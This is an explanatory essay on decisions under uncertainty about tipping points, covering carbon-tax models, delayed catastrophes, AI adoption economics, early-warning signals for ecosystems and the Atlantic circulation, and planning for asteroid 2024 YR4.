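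In such a model, warming safely makes it more likely that no threshold exists, but it can also make the next step riskier. Suppose there is an even chance that no threshold exists, and that if one does, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 5 degrees of warming. If the world reaches 2 degrees safely, the next half degree carries a 7% risk of crossing the threshold. If it reaches 4 degrees safely, the chance that there is no threshold has risen to 80%, but the next half degree carries a 10% risk, because any threshold that exists must lie between 4 and 5 degrees.

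This may help explain why models disagree about how a carbon tax should change as time passes without a tipping point being crossed. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, find that possible tipping points raise the optimal tax by more as time goes on. In a model by Wiskich (2019), learning that tipping has not occurred lowers the tax, which falls relative to output before and during peak temperature. Emissions then rebound. Both results make sense if the tax is high while the world is reaching new temperatures and falls when little further warming lies ahead.

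### When harm follows the threshold by years

These models assume that people find out at once if they have crossed the threshold. But it may take decades to learn that an ice sheet is melting irreversibly. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to skating on thinning ice, which cracks before it gives way. In their model, nobody sees the first crack. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

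Suppose that a single step had a probability *a* of crossing the threshold and that the harm follows after an average delay of *d* years. If the harm is equally likely to begin in any year once triggered, then after *t* quiet years the legacy is

a·e^(−t/d) / (1 − a + a·e^(−t/d)).

The table starts from a 20% chance that the step crossed the threshold.

| Quiet years since the step | Average delay of 2 years | Average delay of 20 years | Average delay of 100 years |
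|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 13% | 18% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 8% | 17% |
| 40 | under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are almost completely reassuring if harm usually follows within two years of its cause, but barely reassuring if it usually takes a century. If emissions reached their present level quickly, much of the risk is recent, and those ten years provide little evidence about it. A planner therefore needs to know the history of emissions as well as their current level. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, reach the same conclusion in a model where passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely.

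One might expect a high legacy to call for more caution. Liski and Salanié show that it can do the opposite. When a planner goes a little further, the extra harm can come about in two ways. The extra step may trigger a catastrophe, or it may worsen one that is already on its way. In the case where the planner should keep expanding and then stop, the stopping point is where the gain from one more unit equals

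λ/(λ + r) · [ (1 − π)·h·D + π·D′ ].

Here π is the legacy, *h* is the chance that one more unit crosses a threshold not yet crossed, *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, and D′ is the increase in that damage from one more unit. The first factor discounts for the delay, where λ is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives and *r* is the discount rate.

Ignoring the discount, if *h* is 5%, *D* is 1,000 and D′ is 10, raising the legacy from 20% to 80% lowers the cost of going further from 42 to 18. The planner has less left to protect and becomes fatalistic. If D′ is 200 instead, the same rise increases the cost from 80 to 170, and it makes sense to pull back. The result depends on whether people can still reduce the damage after crossing the threshold.

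Liski and Salanié apply this to a pandemic in which too many infections might break the health system. If the planner gives most weight to the economy, infections should rise and then level off, at a higher level when the legacy is high. If the planner gives most weight to saving lives, the best policy starts with a complete lockdown and relaxes it as time passes without a breakdown, and infections eventually return to where they began. In a similar model of carbon emissions, the fatalistic policy above a critical legacy is to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain. This model assumes that each extra unit of emissions always brings the same benefit, which few people would accept for the real economy.

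They also suggest that beliefs about the legacy explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could really contain the virus. This explanation works only if the Swedish authorities also thought they could do little to limit the damage. Otherwise, in the same model, a high legacy would have called for a stricter lockdown.

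### Learning by using a risky technology

For a new technology, it matters a great deal whether evidence arrives by itself. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of developing land arrives whether or not anyone develops it, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Two economic models of AI adoption differ on this assumption and lead to different advice about speed.

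In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity growth but may turn out to cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology looks, no matter how few people use it. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, since society has more to lose. Firms that don't bear the full damage will adopt too quickly.

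Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from actual use, so they learn little by delaying. This assumption generally favours faster adoption, which reveals problems sooner, and favours it more strongly if society can reverse the adoption.

A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. It yields 10 per period if it is safe and −50 if it is harmful. A society can adopt it in the first of two periods, or wait and decide in the second.

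| | Evidence arrives with time | Evidence comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Society can reverse adoption | Adopt: 13; wait: 9 | Adopt: 13; wait: 4 |
| Society cannot reverse adoption | Adopt: 8; wait: 9 | Adopt: 8; wait: 4 |

Waiting is better only when evidence arrives by itself and adoption is also permanent. In the bottom right cell, adopting is better only because the technology is a good bet on average, since the society can't act on what it learns. If the possible loss were 120 instead of 60, making the harmful outcome −110, the technology would be a bad bet and the society should not adopt it at full scale, even though it would learn nothing by waiting.

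When evidence comes only from use, a small trial does better in this example than either full adoption or waiting. If the society first uses the original technology at a tenth of full scale, and this reveals as much as full use would, the expected total is 8.9, even if the trial itself is permanent. However, a trial may reveal little about a harm that appears only at scale. In the threshold models, a safe small step doesn't show that a larger one would be safe, and if harm is delayed, even the small step may turn out to be unsafe. The advice to learn by doing is therefore most convincing for harms that appear early, in proportion to use, and while society can still recover, and least convincing for catastrophes that give no clear warning before they happen.

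### Can more precise information cause the failure?

In all of these models, better information can only help whoever receives it. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that when failure is permanent, more precise information can make it more likely. In Kirk's main example, two players share a venture that may or may not be profitable. Each receives a noisy signal and then continues or withdraws, and a single withdrawal ends the venture for good. Kirk concludes that the probability of collapse does not shrink to zero as the signals become more precise, and that only vaguer signals can save the venture.

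The mathematics doesn't support this. In the profitable case the signals centre on 1, and players withdraw if they see a value below some cutoff that is less than 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the chance that at least one player withdraws is 29% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and less than one in a million when the standard deviation is 0.1. Kirk's formula implies the same, but the paper evaluates its limit as 1 when it should be 0. When the venture is unprofitable, precise signals make withdrawal almost certain, but then the players lose nothing by withdrawing.

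The example also contradicts Kirk's claim that, when information is precise, there is no stable outcome in which the venture never fails. Withdrawing yields zero and continuing never yields less, so two players who always continue have no reason to change, however precise their signals are, and the venture never fails. The general proof also has an error. It requires the chance of survival to rise more slowly as beliefs become more optimistic, so that more information, which spreads beliefs apart, lowers average survival. At the critical point, however, Kirk's conditions make the chance of survival rise faster, so more information would raise average survival.

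A narrower claim does hold, which is that news can cause a panic when confidence is just above the point at which people panic, and can prevent one when confidence is just below it. Suppose that a bank's depositors will all withdraw if their confidence in it falls below 50%, and that their confidence is now 60%. The bank will survive if there is no news, but a report that is equally likely to move confidence to 90% or 30% has a one in two chance of destroying it. If confidence starts at 40% instead, the bank will fail without news, and a report that is equally likely to move confidence to 70% or 10% gives it an even chance of survival.

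Even this result holds only if pessimism itself causes the failure and the people involved cannot commit to staying calm. An asteroid doesn't respond to what anyone believes about it, so neither condition applies there. A single decision-maker who is free to ignore a report also can't expect to do worse by receiving it. They may still choose to take more out of a system that looks doomed, and so shorten its life, as in Liski and Salanié's fatalistic case. Where depositors might panic, a government can insure their deposits, which removes the reason for a bank run without hiding the news.

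## Can statistical indicators announce an abrupt change in time?

In the threshold models of the previous section, people find out where the threshold is only by crossing it. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for *early-warning signals*, which are measurable changes in a system's behaviour that they expect to precede an abrupt shift. The best-studied signal is critical slowing down, mentioned in the first section, in which the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers can sometimes measure this while the system still looks healthy, and in principle they don't need a detailed model of the system or the location of the tipping point.

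### Why fluctuations grow near a tipping point

A marble in a bowl on a shaky table rolls back towards the centre after each jolt, quickly if the bowl is steep and slowly if it is shallow. In a shallow bowl, the next jolt often comes before the marble has returned, so the marble wanders further from the centre and its current position is a better guide to its position a moment later.

The most direct way to measure recovery is to disturb the system and time its return. This is risky with a lake, though easy with a jar of algae. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, warns that researchers may not know beforehand what counts as a small disturbance, and that the disturbance could cause the shift they fear. Most researchers therefore observe how the system responds to the random disturbances it already experiences.

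A linear model shows what to look for. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, λ its recovery rate and σ the strength of the random jolts dB:

dx = −λx dt + σ dB.

Without jolts, a displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so 1/λ is the typical recovery time. Over a short time dt, recovery reduces the variance V by 2λV dt, while the jolts increase it by σ² dt. The variance settles where these two amounts are equal:

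V = σ² / (2λ).

Now take two measurements separated by a time Δt. By the second one, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the original displacement remains, and the jolts in between have nothing to do with it. The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, is therefore

ρ = e^(−λΔt).

With σ and Δt both equal to 1, a falling recovery rate has these effects:

| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
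|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

Most of this increase comes late. In the textbook tipping point, a saddle-node bifurcation, the stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. Near that point the system behaves like dx/dt = r − x², where r is the distance to the tipping point. The stable state lies at √r, and the recovery rate there is 2√r. If r shrinks steadily to zero over 100 years, the variance takes 75 years to double and 99 years to grow tenfold.

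Measuring the change takes time as well. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, derive how much data a reliable comparison needs. By their formula, detecting a doubled variance at the 95% confidence level takes a stretch of data roughly 80 times as long as the system's normal recovery time, and an equally long stretch from before the change. Each stretch would last less than three months for a system that recovers in a day, and about 800 years for one that recovers in ten years.

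### Experiments in which the signal appeared

The best evidence that critical slowing down is real comes from experiments in which researchers pushed living systems towards a threshold. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several. In one, yeast cells grew poorly when there were too few of them, so a population below a certain density would die out. When the experimenters brought the density close to that limit, the yeast recovered more slowly and its variance and autocorrelation rose. Cyanobacteria also recovered more slowly as they approached a threshold created by too much light.

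John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually cut the food of laboratory populations of *Daphnia*, a water flea, and kept other populations well fed for comparison. The first signs of slowing down appeared about eight generations before the starved populations reached the point where they could no longer sustain themselves. In the largest experiment, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a whole lake over three years to change its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake as a control. They saw warning signals more than a year before the change was complete.

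A year might be long enough to restrict fishing, but the usable time may be shorter because a shift can become hard to stop well before it is complete. These researchers also had advantages that a manager usually lacks. They had good reason to expect a threshold, they controlled what pushed the system towards it, and they had an undisturbed population or lake for comparison. A manager with only one lake has to decide whether its rising variance is a warning or the result of a few bad years.

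### How many false alarms?

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated how often a manager relying on such indicators would be wrong. They used records of a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, one of Drake and Griffen's water-flea populations, and an ancient climate shift preserved in Antarctic ice. For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, simulated each model 500 times, and counted how often an indicator misclassified the simulations.

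One indicator was a rising trend in variance, and the other compared how well the two models fitted the data. The table gives the false-alarm rate in stable systems when the alarm is set to catch 90% of systems approaching a tipping point.

| Record | Observations | False alarms from rising variance | False alarms from comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
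| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice | 121 | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was close to useless as a warning sign on the two real records, one of water fleas and one of ice. Making the alarm less sensitive didn't help. When Boettiger and Hastings allowed only 5% false alarms, rising variance caught about 5% of the approaching transitions in both cases, no better than guessing, even though they had picked the water-flea population because its variance had risen. Comparing models caught 34% of the transitions for the water fleas and all of them for the ice.

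These are best-case figures, because the simulated systems followed the theory's assumptions. The perfect score for the ice record means only that 121 observations are enough to tell the two fitted models apart. The real climate may not have passed a tipping point of that kind.

False alarms matter most when few systems are in danger. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lakes are heading for collapse. An alarm based on rising variance, with the error rates found for water fleas, would go off at 45 of them and at about 770 of the 950 healthy lakes. A lake where the alarm went off would have a 5.5% risk of collapse, compared with 5% for all the lakes. If the alarm were based on comparing models instead, the risk would be 12%. Few decisions depend on whether a risk is 5% or 5.5%, so an alarm based on rising variance would rarely be worth paying for.

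### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses because they cannot experiment on the climate or wait decades for a fishery to fail. A companion paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), shows how this can mislead them. The prosecutor's fallacy, named after a mistake made in court, is to assume that someone who fits the evidence is probably guilty because an innocent person would be unlikely to fit it. In a 1968 Californian case, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Even when a match is unlikely for any one person, several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

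Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in a constant environment. Nothing was pushing these populations towards a tipping point, so there was no critical slowing down to find. Over a long enough time, 266 of them still collapsed by chance. When the researchers looked only at the period just before each collapse, many of these populations showed strong upward trends in variance and autocorrelation, stronger than in identical populations that survived.

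A population pulled towards its normal size can escape that pull only through a quick run of losses, which looks like high variance and high autocorrelation. Similarly, someone who studied only bankrupt gamblers would find that nearly all had a losing streak just before the end. The streak would be useless as a forecast, since many gamblers have one and recover.

The 266 cases should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of each apparent warning the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. The model comparison did better here too and showed no approach to a tipping point in any of the 266, although Boettiger and Hastings caution that it may not be immune to the bias. A fair test has to include similar systems that did not collapse. Evidence from ancient climate shifts rarely meets this standard, because researchers choose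 episodes that ended in a shift.

### Abrupt changes without slowing down

Even a perfect detector of critical slowing down would miss some disasters, because many abrupt changes happen without it. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describe several cases, mostly from models:

| Cause of the change | Example | Usual indicators beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | A sudden jump in fishing pushes a stock past its threshold | No signal |
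| Chance | A run of bad luck carries a stable population past its threshold | No genuine signal |
| Chaotic food chain | Slightly larger environmental swings wipe out the top predator | Variance stays the same |
| Chaotic prey population | Slightly more predation wipes out the prey | Variance falls |
| Spread across a landscape | Vegetation changes in one place and the change spreads | No slowing down in the system as a whole |

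The signal can also appear in only some of the quantities that could be measured. In a model with young fish, adult fish and predators, it appeared only in the numbers of young fish, and only when the random disturbances affected the young. Some systems also recover more slowly from disturbances when no abrupt change is ahead. In one grazing model, variance and autocorrelation rise as the prey declines smoothly and reversibly.

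The theory assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up. This is a particular worry for the climate, because greenhouse gas concentrations are rising quickly compared with how fast deep oceans and ice sheets respond. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulates a simple system 10,000 times while conditions move steadily past the tipping point, where the system's old state ceases to exist. Variance rises sharply only long after that point, just before the system tips. Even this late warning is clear only across thousands of runs. In a single record, which is all we have of the real climate, the increase is much smaller, and standard methods of removing the underlying trend reduce it further.

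A system may also tip without reaching the usual tipping point if conditions change too quickly for it to keep up. This is called rate-induced tipping. It can resemble pulling a tablecloth from under a glass, where the speed of the pull matters more than the distance.

A late warning can still be useful, because a system can stay near its old state for a while after passing the tipping point. Lohmann notes that people may be able to bring the system back if they reverse the forcing during this period. The length of the period is essentially unpredictable.

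### From a signal to a useful warning

Whether a warning arrives in time depends on the response as much as on the signal. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) tested this in a model of the lake fishery from the first section. The indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun. That could still be early enough to avert a shift caused by fishing, but not one caused by shoreline building. They suggested that researchers look for critical levels of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of just testing whether it has increased.

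In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, published in November 2026, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues separate the steps between a signal and a useful warning in honey bee colonies. They ask whether a colony can undergo a transition that slowing down should precede, whether anyone could detect the slowing in realistic data, and whether it would distinguish colonies that later collapse from those that survive.

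In three models of a bee colony, rising mortality among foragers eventually leads to collapse, and the colony slows down beforehand.

Detection was much harder. With a simulated year of data, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. A significant trend emerged only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten levels of mortality, or about 44 years in total, while an infested colony can collapse within one or two years.

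To test whether colony collapse could be predicted, researchers monitored ten beehives in northern Italy. In 2018, beekeepers treated five against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and left the other five to become infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, since bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer.

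Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With the full 20-minute data, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. A simple fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66, but a sample of ten hives is too small to put much trust in the difference.

The alarm dates are more informative than the scores. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for average temperature after the fact, to give that indicator its best chance. With daily averages, the alarm still went off in all six colonies that survived and in only two of the four that collapsed. With the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten. Hives cool in autumn whether or not the colony is dying, and hive temperature is only loosely related to the number of bees.

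Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable alert could help a beekeeper if it came a month early. That depends on what the beekeeper would otherwise do. Every treated colony in this experiment survived, so treating all the hives worked better than waiting for an alarm would have. An unreliable alert is more useful where treatment is too expensive to give to every colony, provided it picks out the colonies at greater risk, which the temperature alarm failed to do.

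Lakes have been disappointing too, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* makes plain.

### The Atlantic circulation

The most consequential dispute about warning signals today concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Scientists have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so researchers who want a longer record have to infer its strength from indirect evidence.

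Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, subtracting twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. They found that variance and autocorrelation had been above their earlier range since about 1970. They then assumed that the circulation was approaching a saddle-node bifurcation at a steady pace, as in the formula above, and estimated that its recovery rate would reach zero in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

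The interval covers uncertainty within their model but not the choice of model or data. In one of their own checks, subtracting the global average once instead of twice moved the date by 58 years, from 2065 to 2123, and the interval became 2075 to 2288. They preferred the factor of two because it matched other estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. The indicators were also out of date, since each value summarised 50 years of data. The latest one, from data up to 2020, described a period whose midpoint was 1995.

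In the main reply, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict a tipping date from historical data, partly because of the assumptions needed to extend past trends into the future. Their objection concerns the predicted date and is not evidence that the circulation is safe.

Climate models suggest that a warning signal may exist but take centuries to detect. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals in another simulated collapse depended on which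 years they analysed.

Van Westen and colleagues therefore proposed a physics-based signal, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. They concluded from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is on its way to tipping. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), van Westen and Dijkstra simulated a collapse in which the Gulf Stream first drifted north and then, a few decades before the collapse, jumped 219 kilometres within two years. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993.

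A jump of that size would be much easier to recognise than a small rise in variance. But the warning time comes from one simulation in which fresh water increased slowly, and the observed drift matches only the gradual stage before the jump. The drift may be a sign of weakening circulation rather than approaching collapse.

There may also be more than one kind of collapse. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a simple model in which deep water stops forming in one region before another, and it is hard to tell from the indicators whether a partial or a full collapse will follow. In the 2026 paper, Lohmann calls this kind of problem a catch-22. Critical slowing down was appealing because it required no realistic model of the system, but researchers need such a model to find out what kind of change a signal indicates.

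In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the world warms and that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in real-world use. False alarms were a significant concern. The experts disagreed about whether the circulation has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could make it tip. They also disagreed about whether temperatures in the unusually cool patch of the North Atlantic, on which the 2065 estimate depends, are a reliable guide to the circulation.

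Recent papers have not resolved these disagreements. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports concern, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that no model in the UN climate panel's latest full assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel was less confident in this finding than it had been in earlier assessments.

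*Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (SciTechDaily, 2026) describes research from Utrecht University suggesting that the circulation may have no fixed breaking point in degrees of warming, because its survival could depend on how fast the world warms. If so, fast forcing could cause a collapse with little or no slowing down beforehand. Slower warming could then prevent the collapse, as well as allow more time to watch for a signal.

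Direct measurements are unlikely to show soon whether a collapse is coming. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that scientists need at least 29 to 67 years of measurements to detect a decline with 90% confidence. Counting from 2004, they would detect one between 2033 and 2071 at the earliest, and a decline alone would not establish that a collapse was coming. A government that waits for a clear statistical signal before cutting emissions is therefore relying on evidence that is unlikely to arrive in time. By the rule for late evidence derived earlier, waiting is a poor choice if the risk already justifies the cost of the cuts.

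## How was a decision on asteroid 2024 YR4 prepared before the answer was known?

Nobody can say when the evidence about the Atlantic circulation will be good enough to act on, but astronomers can often work out when the next useful observations of an asteroid will come and roughly how much they will learn from them. They did this in early 2025 for 2024 YR4, which for about three weeks had a probability above 1% of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

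### From discovery to all-clear

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. It was already moving away and growing fainter. It orbits the Sun about once every four years, so it would come close again in December 2028 and December 2032. Astronomers estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to severely damage a city.

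NASA commissioned a review of the episode, and *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives a detailed chronology. The table combines this chronology with updates from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

| Date | Probability of hitting the Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and ESA meet to assess the rising estimate |
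| 27 January | Just over 1% | The estimate crosses the notification threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notify the United Nations |
| 5 February | 1.6% | Mission planners decide to wait |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halve the estimate |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The estimate is back below the threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | All-clear |

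Two international groups had agreed beforehand on the asteroid size and impact probability that would prompt them to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies, notifies the UN when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has an impact probability above 1%. Before 2024 YR4, it had done so only in exercises. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies prepare a joint response, becomes active when the probability is above 1% and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres.

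Centres at NASA, at ESA and in Italy independently calculated the probability of impact. In late January NASA's estimate was about 0.5% and ESA's was 0.99%, a small difference that mattered because ESA's was so close to the 1% threshold. The centres compared how they weighted the observations and, according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), agreed to accept minor differences but to cross 1% at the same time. Their estimates still differed at the peak on 18 February, when NASA's was 3.1%, ESA's 2.8% and the Italian centre's 2.3%.

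### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The strip of possible positions described in the first section is almost a line, because early tracking determines the plane of an asteroid's orbit much more precisely than its position along the orbit. According to Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, positions on this line up to 8,200 km on either side of the Earth's centre lead to an impact. This distance is more than the Earth's radius because gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss.

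Let *m* be the distance along the line from the Earth to the best estimate of the asteroid's position, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve much wider than the Earth, the probability of impact is about

P = 16,400 / (σ√(2π)) · e^(−m²/(2σ²)),

with distances in kilometres. Better tracking reduces σ, which has two opposite effects. It packs the possible positions more densely, which raises the first factor, and it makes a position as far from the best estimate as the Earth less plausible, which lowers the second. The probability is highest when σ equals *m*.

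Later observations showed that 2024 YR4 would pass about 280,000 km from the Earth, measured along this line. If the best estimate had been there all along, the probability would have changed like this:

| Uncertainty σ | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.6% |
| 500,000 km | 1.1% |
| 280,000 km | 1.4% |
| 140,000 km | 0.6% |
| 70,000 km | 0.003% |

The probability rises slowly and then falls quickly. The actual peak was higher than 1.4% because the best estimate also moved. By the formula, the best estimate was within about 130,000 km of the Earth when the probability was 3.1%.

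An asteroid on a collision course would have shown the same early rise in estimated impact probability, so planners had no reason to think the risk was higher than the current estimate.

### What planners would have faced in 2028

Ground telescopes could follow 2024 YR4 only until about early April 2025, and would not see it again until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. If the risk had still been unresolved in April, planners would have had to choose between preparing a mission against an asteroid that would probably miss and waiting until 2028. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* quotes Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads planetary defence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, as saying "we couldn't afford to wait for four years".

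Barbee and colleagues worked out launch dates for missions to the asteroid in case it was going to hit the Moon. The possible Moon impact fell on the same day as the possible Earth impact, and the launch dates depend mainly on the asteroid's orbit, so they would have been much the same for an Earth impact.

| Mission | When it would have to leave | Could planners wait until June 2028 to start? |
|---|---|---|
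| Divert OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Apophis, to fly past | November 2026 to June 2027 | No |
| Fly past with Janus, a pair of small spacecraft in storage | Early June or early December 2028 | No, or only just |
| Build a new scout | Late 2028 for the best options | No |
| Break up the asteroid with a nuclear explosion | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Yes |
| Break up the asteroid by ramming it | April 2030 to April 2032 | Yes |

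So waiting would have left time to destroy the asteroid, but probably not to scout it first. Barbee and colleagues strongly prefer to scout first because the asteroid's size and density determine how hard a spacecraft must hit it. An even earlier scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, but Borzych reports that nobody could have got one ready in time.

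Waiting could also have limited the options for OSIRIS-APEX. A manoeuvre in November 2026 would have let the spacecraft fly past both 2024 YR4 and Apophis. Diverting it in June 2027 would have needed only a tiny manoeuvre, smaller than the one in 2026, but would have meant giving up the visit to Apophis.

Deflection, the method most planners prefer, would have been even harder. Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, calculate that a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched between late 2027 and late 2028, could shift the asteroid's 2032 position by 1,000 km. That would help if the asteroid were going to graze the Earth, but an asteroid heading for the Earth's centre has to move 8,200 km.

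Barbee and colleagues find that changing the asteroid's speed by 0.11 cm per second in November 2028, the best moment, would shift it by 1,314 km. Preventing a central hit would take a shift of 8,200 km, and so a change of about 0.7 cm per second. Their rule of thumb for keeping an asteroid in one piece limits the change to a tenth of its escape velocity, or about 0.34 cm per second for a typical estimate of this asteroid's mass. The push needed might therefore have broken the asteroid and left large fragments still heading for the Earth. The spacecraft would also have had to arrive within about five months of the asteroid's reappearance, so somebody would have had to build it beforehand.

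Although its threshold had been met, SMPAG decided on 31 January that it was too early to act, and on 5 February it called specific mission recommendations "premature". It promised to reassess by late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or sooner if the threat grew. Waiting for this known deadline was sensible because a three-month delay would do little harm and the observations due in those months would probably settle the matter. Meanwhile, engineers studied possible missions informally, and astronomers began asking for time on the largest telescopes in case they needed it.

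### Forecasting what the evidence would show

The planners also had an estimate of what those observations would probably show. At a meeting of the warning network on 4 February, Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, presented a simulation of how the impact probability might change. Such a simulation takes an orbit that fits the existing observations and treats it as the true one. It then generates the measurements telescopes would make, with realistic errors, and recalculates the impact probability after each. Repeating this for many orbits gives a range of ways the probability could change. Farnocchia assumed measurement errors of 50 milliarcseconds, about one 70,000th of a degree.

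The impact probability would most likely fall below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view. In the worst case it would exceed 20%, and there was a "non-negligible possibility" that a significant risk would remain when observations ended. According to the minutes published by IAWN (2025), the network planned to issue another notification if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid disappeared from view.

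Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, so we can check forecasts of how the estimate will change. From 1.6%, the chance of ever reaching 10% is at most 16%, because a higher chance would push the average above 1.6%. An earlier forecast seems to fail this check. Borzych reports that in mid-January Farnocchia saw a 70% chance of the estimate passing 1%, but NASA's estimate was still 0.55% on 21 January, which allows at most a 55% chance. Farnocchia may have used different inputs. The estimate did later pass 1%, but a single outcome can't show that 70% was right.

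Such projections also help in choosing between sources of evidence. In February ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, then on its way to other asteroids, could observe 2024 YR4. Observations from Lucy might have reduced the uncertainty tenfold, but NASA decided against them because they carried significant risk and cost, and it expected ground telescopes to achieve the same reduction within a month.

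### Buying an earlier answer about the Moon

As the asteroid's possible positions moved away from the Earth, more of them fell on the Moon. The probability of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% on 19 February to 1.7% on 24 February, and to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope made a last observation in May 2025. A lunar impact would not endanger people on the ground, but its debris could raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days, threatening astronauts and satellites.

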